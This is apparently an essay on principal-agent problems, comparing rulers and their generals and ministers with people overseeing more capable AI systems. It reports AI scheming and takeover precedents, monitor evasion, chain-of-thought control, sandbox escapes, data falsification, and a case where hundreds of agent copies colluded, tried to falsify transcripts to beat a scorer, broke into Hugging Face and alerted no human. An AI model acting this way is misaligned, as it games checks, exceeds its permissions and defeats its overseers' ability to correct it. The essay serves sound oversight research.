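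In their model, the ruler picks a general and gives him resources. His competence multiplies those resources, so the strength of his army, *x*, is competence times resources. He can then attempt a coup against the ruler's own guards, whose strength is 1, and he succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1). Whoever holds power afterwards has to face an outside threat of size *T*, which the general's army defeats with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, keeping his place in the existing order is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. Comparing his two options shows that he stays loyal if

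*T* ≥ (*x*/*c*) × [*x*/(*x* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

A larger threat makes an army of a given strength more loyal, because the general is less likely to survive and benefit from a successful coup. A stronger army needs a larger threat to keep it loyal.

McMahon and Slantchev plot their results for *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.3 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler, with a small threat of 1 and a large one of 4. For these values, their formulas give an ideal army strength of 3 against the small threat. But a general with that army would rebel, so the ruler keeps it at about 2.2, which lowers her chance of survival from the 75% she would have with a loyal army of strength 3 to 69%. Against the large threat she wants an army of strength 4, and she can build it safely because the general stays loyal with any strength up to about 4.5.

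When the ruler knows how large the threat is, there are never any coups. The dilemma disappears in the sense that she can always find an army size that keeps the general loyal, though the army may be weaker than she would like. She also always hires the most competent general available. If he is twice as good, she gives him half the resources and gets an equally strong army for less money, so his greater capability does her no harm even though his ambitions are unchanged.

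The ruler faces the dilemma again when only the general knows the size of the threat. This is quite likely, since assessing threats is part of his job. The table gives the ruler's chance of survival when she is certain of the threat, whether or not she is right.

| What the ruler believes | The threat is really small | The threat is really large |
|---|---|---|
| Threat is small, so army of 2.2 | 69%, general loyal | 35%, general loyal |
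| Threat is large, so army of 4 | 4%, general attempts a coup | 50%, general loyal |

Overestimating the threat is a far worse mistake than underestimating it. A ruler who is unsure how large the threat is gives the general somewhat less than he would need for a large one. But if she thinks a large threat is likely enough, she still gives him an army that he would use against her if the threat turned out to be small.

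The model also assumes that she can see how competent he is. McMahon and Slantchev leave the case where she can't to later research, but their formulas suggest that if she gives him an army she expects to have a strength of 2.2, and he is twice as capable as she thinks, its real strength is about 4.4. Against a small threat, he would then attempt a coup with an 81% chance of success. So a ruler can cope with a capable general as long as she knows roughly how capable he is, but she is in danger if she underestimates him.

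If the general has a larger stake in the existing order, with *b* at 0.45 instead of 0.25, he stays loyal with an army of 3 whatever the threat, and the ruler doesn't have to weaken him at all. McMahon and Slantchev think this is why rulers recruit officers from privileged groups, as South Africa did under apartheid. Giving the general a larger stake reduces his misalignment, which lets the ruler make use of more capability.

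### Do rulers really prefer incompetent generals?

The two models disagree about whom a ruler should hire, mostly because they define "competence" differently. McMahon and Slantchev object that in Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier's incompetence doesn't make the enemy more likely to win. If an incompetent minister also loses battles, hiring him because his loyalty costs less looks much less attractive.

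McMahon and Slantchev test their view on Saddam Hussein. When the Iran-Iraq War began in 1980, his commanders were loyal Ba'athists, many of whom proved incompetent. He replaced many of them with better officers as the war went on. If he had tolerated talent only because of the danger from Iran, he should have removed these officers when the war ended in 1988. McMahon and Slantchev found that, of 27 members of the 1987–88 high command, 11 kept their posts, 8 were promoted, 2 died, 2 retired, and the fate of the other 4 is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of those still living.

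McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. They follow the officers only until 1990 or 1991, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so the country was not at peace for long. They also explain the bad appointments of 1980 as an honest mistake, because they think Saddam believed good Ba'athists made good commanders. That may well be true, but a theory is hard to refute when any incompetent appointee can be explained as a mistake.

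Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from the agent himself. He can try to become the next ruler, and would then face the same problem with his own agents. Most rulers in the model choose an agent of middling competence, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. More competent rulers can risk appointing more competent agents. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied for most of his rule on the very able İsmet İnönü. A ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a contest for power may do best with no deputy. Gehlbach names this case after Idi Amin, who had no regular right-hand man in his eight years in power.

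Talent is a bigger problem for the ruler in Gehlbach's model than in McMahon and Slantchev's, probably because their ruler can cancel out a general's talent by giving him fewer soldiers, while Gehlbach's has to share the spoils of power to keep an agent from attempting a coup. Of these results, Gehlbach's is the closest to the case of an agent more capable than its principal. It supports caution, because the rulers who most need help are the least able to accept it safely. The result comes from an informal preview of unfinished work, so the details may change.

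### How often do coups succeed?

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. It classifies 472 as realized coups, 408 as failed attempts, and 281 as conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, 54% of the 880 attempts succeeded. Counting conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate to 41%.

The totals depend on how a coup is defined. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used dataset, count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions to their data would follow.

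The success rate of about one half covers only attempted coups, so it doesn't show that a typical general has an even chance of taking over. People mostly attempt coups when they expect to win, as the well-informed vizier does, and nobody can count the plots that were only discussed. Nearly eleven attempts a year worldwide is also few, given how many officers command soldiers. According to figures that McMahon and Slantchev cite, coups accounted for nearly 9% of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004. In dictatorships, they accounted for more than two thirds of irregular changes between 1945 and 2002.

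Some evidence supports the idea that outside threats keep armies loyal. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to march on the capital.

Even so, a successful coup is much worse for the principal than typical occupational fraud. A dishonest employee usually takes a small part of what the employer has, and the employer can dismiss him afterwards. A ruler overthrown in a coup loses all her power and often her life, and she has nobody to appeal to.

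### Do ministers overthrow child rulers?

Robin Hanson thinks a twelve-year-old monarch may well gain from having a more capable minister. Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, replied with a list of real child monarchs who fared badly. Edward V was twelve when he became king of England in 1483. Within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III, and he probably had the boy killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong also mentioned the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. But Guangxu was 27 by then, so his case better supports Armstrong's further point that advisers have also deposed many adult rulers.

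One reader replied to Armstrong that the useful comparison is between child rulers and adult ones. A list of deposed children can't show that their youth led to their overthrow. If ministers overthrew child and adult rulers at the same rate, then a wider gap in ability between ruler and minister apparently didn't make overthrow more likely.

The historical evidence on this is indirect. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* reports that nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and that a child's succession did not inevitably bring instability. Ward's *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship* compares eight cases from north-western Europe between about 1050 and 1250, and suggests that earlier accounts exaggerated the disorder under boy kings. Many children therefore reigned without meeting Edward V's fate, but this does not show whether child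 rulers were overthrown more often than adults.

Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies from 1000 to 1799 and found that monarchs with more living relatives were less likely to lose the throne to members of the elite. Male relatives mainly reduced the danger from outside the family, while female relatives also reduced the danger from inside it. One possible reason is that a woman could seldom take the crown herself and often stood to lose her position if the monarch fell. If so, a queen mother was a relatively safe regent for a young king, however able she was, because she had far less to gain from replacing him than an ambitious uncle like Richard had.

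Even a proper count of depositions would be hard to interpret. Children mostly came to the throne where the rules of succession were firm, since elsewhere some adult would have pushed them aside before they were crowned. These were probably also the places where overthrowing a ruler of any age was hardest. Comparing children with adults also varies the ruler's ability, while Hanson's claim was about the minister's. To test that claim, we would need to know if child rulers with brilliant regents did better or worse than those with dull ones.

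Armstrong's broader objection, which doesn't depend on such a count, is that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, which punish them if they betray their principals too blatantly. Kings often had no such protection. Modern employers' modest losses to their employees may therefore be due to courts and contracts as much as to the agents themselves. If so, we can infer little from those losses about an agent that such institutions could not restrain.

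### Cortés

Hernán Cortés went further than any minister on Armstrong's list. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose him to lead an expedition to the Mexican coast, then lost confidence in him and tried to remove him from command. Cortés sailed anyway in 1519. He had his men establish a town, and its council declared him answerable directly to the king of Spain. When Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. By August 1521 he had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.

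*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses this story and the conquests of Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everybody else combined. Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought it couldn't. Cortés was much weaker than the Aztecs when he arrived, and he won largely by exploiting existing divisions. Kokotajlo also thinks that Cortés and Pizarro are precedents for what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

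Cortés depended heavily on native allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had already been thinking about rebelling. Afterwards, Kokotajlo recounts, the Spanish betrayed these allies and took control of the region, violating the treaties they had signed.

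Historians generally give allies and epidemics much of the credit for the conquest, and readers of the post raised the same objection. Smallpox had killed enormous numbers of people by the final siege and left the Aztec chain of command in ruins. A small force with better weapons might have failed against a healthy, united empire. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso succeeded without help from disease, but Afonso captured trading ports rather than whole civilisations, and successful attacks on ports are common in history. Kokotajlo eventually accepted that his argument needed the target to be in disarray already, though he thought this was fairly common. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

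Velázquez lost nearly everything he had hoped to gain from the expedition, but the king of Spain gained an empire from Cortés's disobedience and made Cortés governor of it in 1522. Within a few years the king had sent officials to take over the government, and in 1535 he sent a viceroy. Cortés could defeat the soldiers of Velázquez, his immediate principal, but he could not replace the king, whose approval he needed because his men wanted a legal title to what they had taken.

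### Why constitutional states have so few coups

An agent's strength is not enough on its own to endanger its principal. Successful coups are rare in established constitutional democracies, including some with the most powerful armies in the world, such as the United States. Bolivia, whose army is far weaker, has had more than twenty coup attempts since 1950.

Part of the reason is that the law in such a state doesn't depend on the survival of one person. Return to the illustration, and suppose there is an 80% chance that courts and loyal officials outlast the ruler and punish the vizier even if the plot against her works. They also take away his bribe. A perfect judge who knows that the enemy is strong will now defect only if

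0.2*B* − 0.8 × 5 > 1, so *B* > 25.

When punishment depended on the ruler, the informed vizier would accept any bribe above 1. Now that it doesn't, bribing him takes more than bribing the uninformed vizier did, so the government can risk employing people with good judgement.

Dividing power also helps prevent coups. McMahon and Slantchev report a study by Powell, which found fewer coups, and fewer successful ones, in countries that keep parallel armed forces or extensive security services. They doubt the study's measure of military resources, and dictators use these methods as much as democracies do. A constitutional state also separates the people who approve the army's budget, command its units and judge its officers, and most of them would have to go along with a coup for it to last. Law may still get too much credit for preventing coups, since constitutional democracies also tend to be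 rich, and a bad economy makes coups more likely.

Viziers, generals and conquistadors all needed many other people's help. Richard III had to win over nobles, a modern general needs officers who will follow his orders against their own government, and even Cortés needed around a hundred native warriors for every Spaniard. These cases therefore apply best to an AI system that must also persuade people to help it, and less well to one that could do the work of the soldiers and officials itself. They still give a reason to distrust good behaviour as evidence of loyalty. A disloyal vizier who judges the odds perfectly will serve faithfully while the ruler's enemies are weak, and during that time nobody can distinguish him from a loyal one.

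## Can people check the work of an AI agent more capable than they are?

A ruler who cannot tell whether a vizier is loyal or waiting for a chance to betray him can still check the vizier's work. Principals check agents by judging their results, watching their actions or judging their character. A growing gap in capability between principal and agent affects each method differently.

Judging an agent's results works if the principal can recognize a good result. She often can't with expert services such as car repairs, and people tend to give more capable agents more work whose quality they cannot judge. Checking results also misses harm that nobody was looking for, such as the lethal side effect in Garrett's carbon dioxide example.

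The principal can learn from watching an agent's actions only if she understands what they are for. Crude misconduct stays visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, finds that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without further evidence. Subtle misconduct is harder to spot, because a system that does poor research on purpose looks much like one that makes honest mistakes. The more capable the agent is than the principal, the less she knows about how well it should have done.

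Judging an agent's character means predicting how it would behave if it could get away with misconduct. Employers rely on references, interviews, past conduct and sometimes tests. A more capable agent is better at recognising tests, so its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Formal and real authority

A principal who can't evaluate an agent's proposals usually approves them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) explains why, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A board has formal authority over a merger, but if only the chief executive understands the deal, he has the real authority.

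In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them. At least one would be disastrous, so a principal who knows nothing never picks at random. She either does nothing or accepts what the agent proposes. Let *B* be the value of her best project, *E* the probability that she finds out which it is, and *e* the probability that the agent learns what the projects are worth. When the agent gets its favourite project, she can expect a share α of *B*. Before the cost of her own research, her expected gain is

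*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.6 and the agent always knows the projects. She expects 92 if she can evaluate eight proposals in ten, but 64 if she can evaluate only one in ten. In the second case, she approves the other nine without understanding them, which is sensible because she would get nothing by refusing.

She also has less reason to check a more capable agent. Raising *E* is worth *B*(1 − *e*α) to her, because a successful check replaces whatever the agent would have proposed with the project she likes best. If *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, that value falls from 70 to 40. She therefore does less research as the agent improves, even though its goals are the same and checking is no harder.

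She still gains when the agent improves, as Hanson would expect. But as in the earlier delegation model, she can lose badly if she misjudges how far its aims differ from hers, and the less she checks, the longer she will take to find out.

### Why checking might remain feasible

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Even if nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number, anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see if they are right. Similarly, a simple program can verify a suitably written mathematical proof that took a genius to discover. The gap in capability hardly matters in such cases. It matters more when the principal has to decide what to test, as the developers in SpecBench did, and much useful work has no complete test.

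The principal can also get help from other AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Debate, a judge who hasn't seen the source material decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides whether the system escaped.

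Engels and colleagues measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games for every one lost. They estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points stronger. The trusted model may do this in steps, overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

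| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap | What improved with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judging, but not debating |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides, detection more than deception |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides, planting flaws more than finding them |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitoring, but not escaping |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues also find that success declines further when the systems being overseen are stronger. If a failure is permanent, the risk accumulates each time oversight is repeated. With a 10% chance of failure each time, for example, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds.

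However, the low success rates are due more to weak overseers than to clever opponents. In Debate and Wargames, models with more general ability were hardly any better at defeating oversight. In Backdoor Code, they more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the inspector. This is mildly encouraging for human overseers, whose abilities stay much the same while AI systems improve. But it may only mean that the games gave stronger models little opportunity to use their extra ability.

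The games have several limitations. The models worked against their overseers because the researchers told them to, and they only role-played escaping, which is very different from actually doing it. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The two debaters never colluded against the judge, though real systems might. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences and is only a rough guide.

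Anthropic now does something similar in practice. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, monitors the company's internal use of its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, the monitor flagged 97% of attempts to carry out a secret side task. It also caught 14 of 15 attacks devised by AI models, but almost none of those that used the best strategy found by a human tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

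The monitor flags about 1% of ordinary traffic, a second stage filters out 95% of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stages didn't pass them on. So even with AI monitors, people can miss incidents that were flagged, because only a few cases reach them.

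An experiment by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, suggests that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the weakest sandbox, with its safeguards turned off, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

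### Training the agent's motives

Unlike an employer, a developer can retrain an agent whose motives turn out to be wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions, then tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Training reduced these outcomes more than the written policy did, at least in situations similar to those OpenAI had trained for.

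Anthropic made a similar correction after people inside the company started using Mythos Preview. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Anthropic added training exercises that penalised such behaviour. It made the exercises unlike its own tests so that the model couldn't do well merely by learning the tests. All the severe incidents it observed involved versions from before its most effective corrections.

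The main limit is that developers don't know exactly what their training produced. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training, but when it first let employees use the model, it didn't realise how much risk the model posed. It also found that a technical error had exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes, and it doesn't know how much this affected the finished model. Developers who retrain a model still have to find out whether the retraining worked.

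### Running the same situation again

A developer can present an AI agent with the same temptation thousands of times, erasing its memory after each trial, which no one can do with a human agent. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and OpenAI reports that the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 runs out of 100. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 more runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do.

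Developers can also replay ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to that point, and had Sol and Astra each produce the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. To compare two employees this way, a company would have to give them thousands of identical jobs without letting either learn from one job to the next.

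Repeating tests reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the agent behaves differently when tested. Suppose a system would misbehave in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, it will misbehave in about 50 of 10,000 runs, and the developer will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by half. If it recognises 99% of them, it will misbehave about once, and the developer may conclude that it is almost perfectly safe.

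Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Given this and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra voiced such suspicions 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%. Excluding those cases made little difference to the comparison, which is reassuring, but this removes only the cases where the models wrote their suspicions down.

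Models also sometimes suspect they are being tested during real use. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), reports an OpenAI study in which six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real Codex use. A model that often mistook real work for a test might behave well in both, but that safety would be fragile.

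A test can also miss the situation in which a model misbehaves. In four exercises, Anthropic checked its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The audits succeeded in the first three but missed the most recent model, which wrote flawed code only under particular conditions. Anthropic's monitoring of actual use did detect that model's harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a system after it passes its tests.

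### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading this text for signs of an intention to misbehave was a promising but fragile way to oversee AI. An employer can ask an employee to explain a decision but can't read the thinking that led to it.

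A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

The better argument for reading a model's reasoning is that the model needs to write it out to do difficult tasks. A neural network can do only a limited number of steps before it produces the next piece of text, so it has to write down intermediate results to carry out a long calculation. Anthropic therefore claims only that Mythos Preview may leave important things out of its reasoning but probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about them without writing something legible.

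This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing anything. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

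Models have also become much better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their weakness at this as a safeguard. The researchers asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported success rates from 0.1% to 15.4%.

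Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI was still investigating the cause but was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded Astra for what its reasoning looked like.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less and leaving out evidence a monitor needs, and in several tests the difference largely disappeared when its reasoning was longer. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

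A model that can control its reasoning also doesn't necessarily intend to deceive. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that in some tests in a later OpenAI study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, a paper from October 2026, reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. That helps anyone reading those steps, but not when a model writes none.

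On average, OpenAI's monitors did much better when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. AISI found the opposite in one simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has published an explanation. Models from the same family may miss the same problems. Perhaps a monitor also fails to flag some bad actions it would otherwise have caught because the reasoning gives a plausible account of them.

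### Examining internal states and switching the agent off

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system begins with probes that check these activations for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the reasoning and actions, and serious cases go to people.

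Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns in Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test, then measured the model's behaviour again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that test recognition had made the earlier results look somewhat too good.

Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic tests. Activations may remain informative as models learn to write less, because the network has to compute its answer somewhere. But researchers need to know which patterns to look for, and a more capable model may have motives or plans that they haven't learned to recognise.

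Finally, a principal can switch an AI system off, whereas a dismissed employee can go to a rival or sue, and a general may refuse to leave. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a model's work. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

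OpenAI also ran the new system on records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had left their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This check is useful but easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI designed the system after learning what had happened.

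An off switch can't reverse harm that has already happened, and it only helps if somebody knows when to use it. Using it also becomes more disruptive as people hand over more of their work to AI. In Christiano's scenario of 100 billion AI employees, a principal might hesitate to stop a system on suspicion alone.

### Do these advantages grow or shrink?

So far, the ability to change an AI system seems to be holding up better than the ability to see what it is doing. But developers have to observe a system to know whether a change improved it. OpenAI's comparison of the replayed Codex tasks, for example, relied on a monitor that read the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

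Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious violations, so that the 73 flags represent about 81 violations. If Astra also committed 81, the monitor must have missed 58% of them to raise only 34 flags. That would be a very large drop in performance, but it is possible, since AISI's monitor missed 51% of Astra's violations when it read the reasoning. The workplace tests are better evidence that Astra improved, because they counted harmful outcomes.

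OpenAI expects people's ability to read models' reasoning to keep shrinking. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. It calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's own tests, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

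Part of this decline results from developers' choices about model size and design. According to Инк, OpenAI has found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company under competitive pressure may not want to use it. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to a new architecture in Astra, mainly because they feared other companies would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

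In late 2026, a principal can still learn far more about an AI system than a ruler could about a vizier. But the advantages that depend on observation shrink as AI systems become more capable, unless developers put resources into preserving them. If these advantages shrink far enough, the principal will still have the formal authority to retrain the system or switch it off, but won't know when to use it.

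## What changes when the workforce is many copies of one AI system?

Tips from an agent's colleagues protect a principal who can't judge the agent's work herself, but this depends on employees differing from one another. A scheme that tempts one employee may disgust a second and frighten a third. A company that replaces its staff with copies of one AI model loses much of this variety, because the copies run on the same learned parameters. Any flaw that training left in the model is in every copy, so the copies may all fail in the same way at the same time, which is called correlated failure.

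Suppose each of ten people has a 0.1 probability of joining a fraud, whatever the others do. Now suppose ten copies of a model replace them, sharing a single disposition that has a 0.1 probability of being bad and determines what all ten do.

| | Ten independent people | Ten copies with one disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who join | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody joins | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten join | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

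Suppose ten people each have an independent 10% chance of committing fraud. Ten copies of one AI system also have a 10% chance each, but either all of them join or none do. If each fraudster steals $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 in both cases. But if the fraud works only when all ten take part, perhaps because each has to approve the payment, it is a billion times as likely to succeed with the copies. Dividing up jobs could therefore be nearly useless as a defence against copies of one model.

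Real cases fall between these extremes. Employees share pressures, as the thousands who opened false accounts at Wells Fargo did. Copies of a model receive different instructions and read different documents, so they don't all behave alike. Suppose the shared flaw exists with probability 0.1, but each copy acts on it only half the time, depending on its own situation. All ten copies then join in about once in 10,000 cases, about a million times as often as the ten independent people.

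Copies share good dispositions too. An employer has to hope that each new recruit is honest, but a developer that makes one model honest can run as many honest copies as it likes. In the table, at least one of the ten people joins the fraud 65% of the time, so an employer has to expect some dishonesty and maintain controls against it. An organisation staffed by copies might see no dishonesty for years and drop those controls, even though it would need them if the model had a flaw that appears only in certain situations.

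### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, nearly all of them copies of one OpenAI research model, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company didn't pay them, but it set the scope of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from their report.

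OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that any other method would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

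OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. It meant each to work alone, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of each other's work. On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave short messages in the store and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it.

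The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise without doing it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. OpenAI was running no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer. Agents shut down after submitting, however, so none could tell the others that this worked. The agents therefore spent days working together to get past a check that didn't exist, including by trying to falsify their transcripts.

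The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Some agents targeted the company's servers because they might hold records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that someone had left exposed online, and early the next day it found a way to read private files. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. They infer that the main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. Many agents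 had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack. The investigators don't describe them separately, but most probably didn't refuse. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part, so at most about 50 had a good opportunity to join and didn't. Most of the other agents that didn't join had probably stopped running by then or arrived later.

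Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that decided to take no part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third obeyed.

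No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none of them would report it would be less than one in a thousand.

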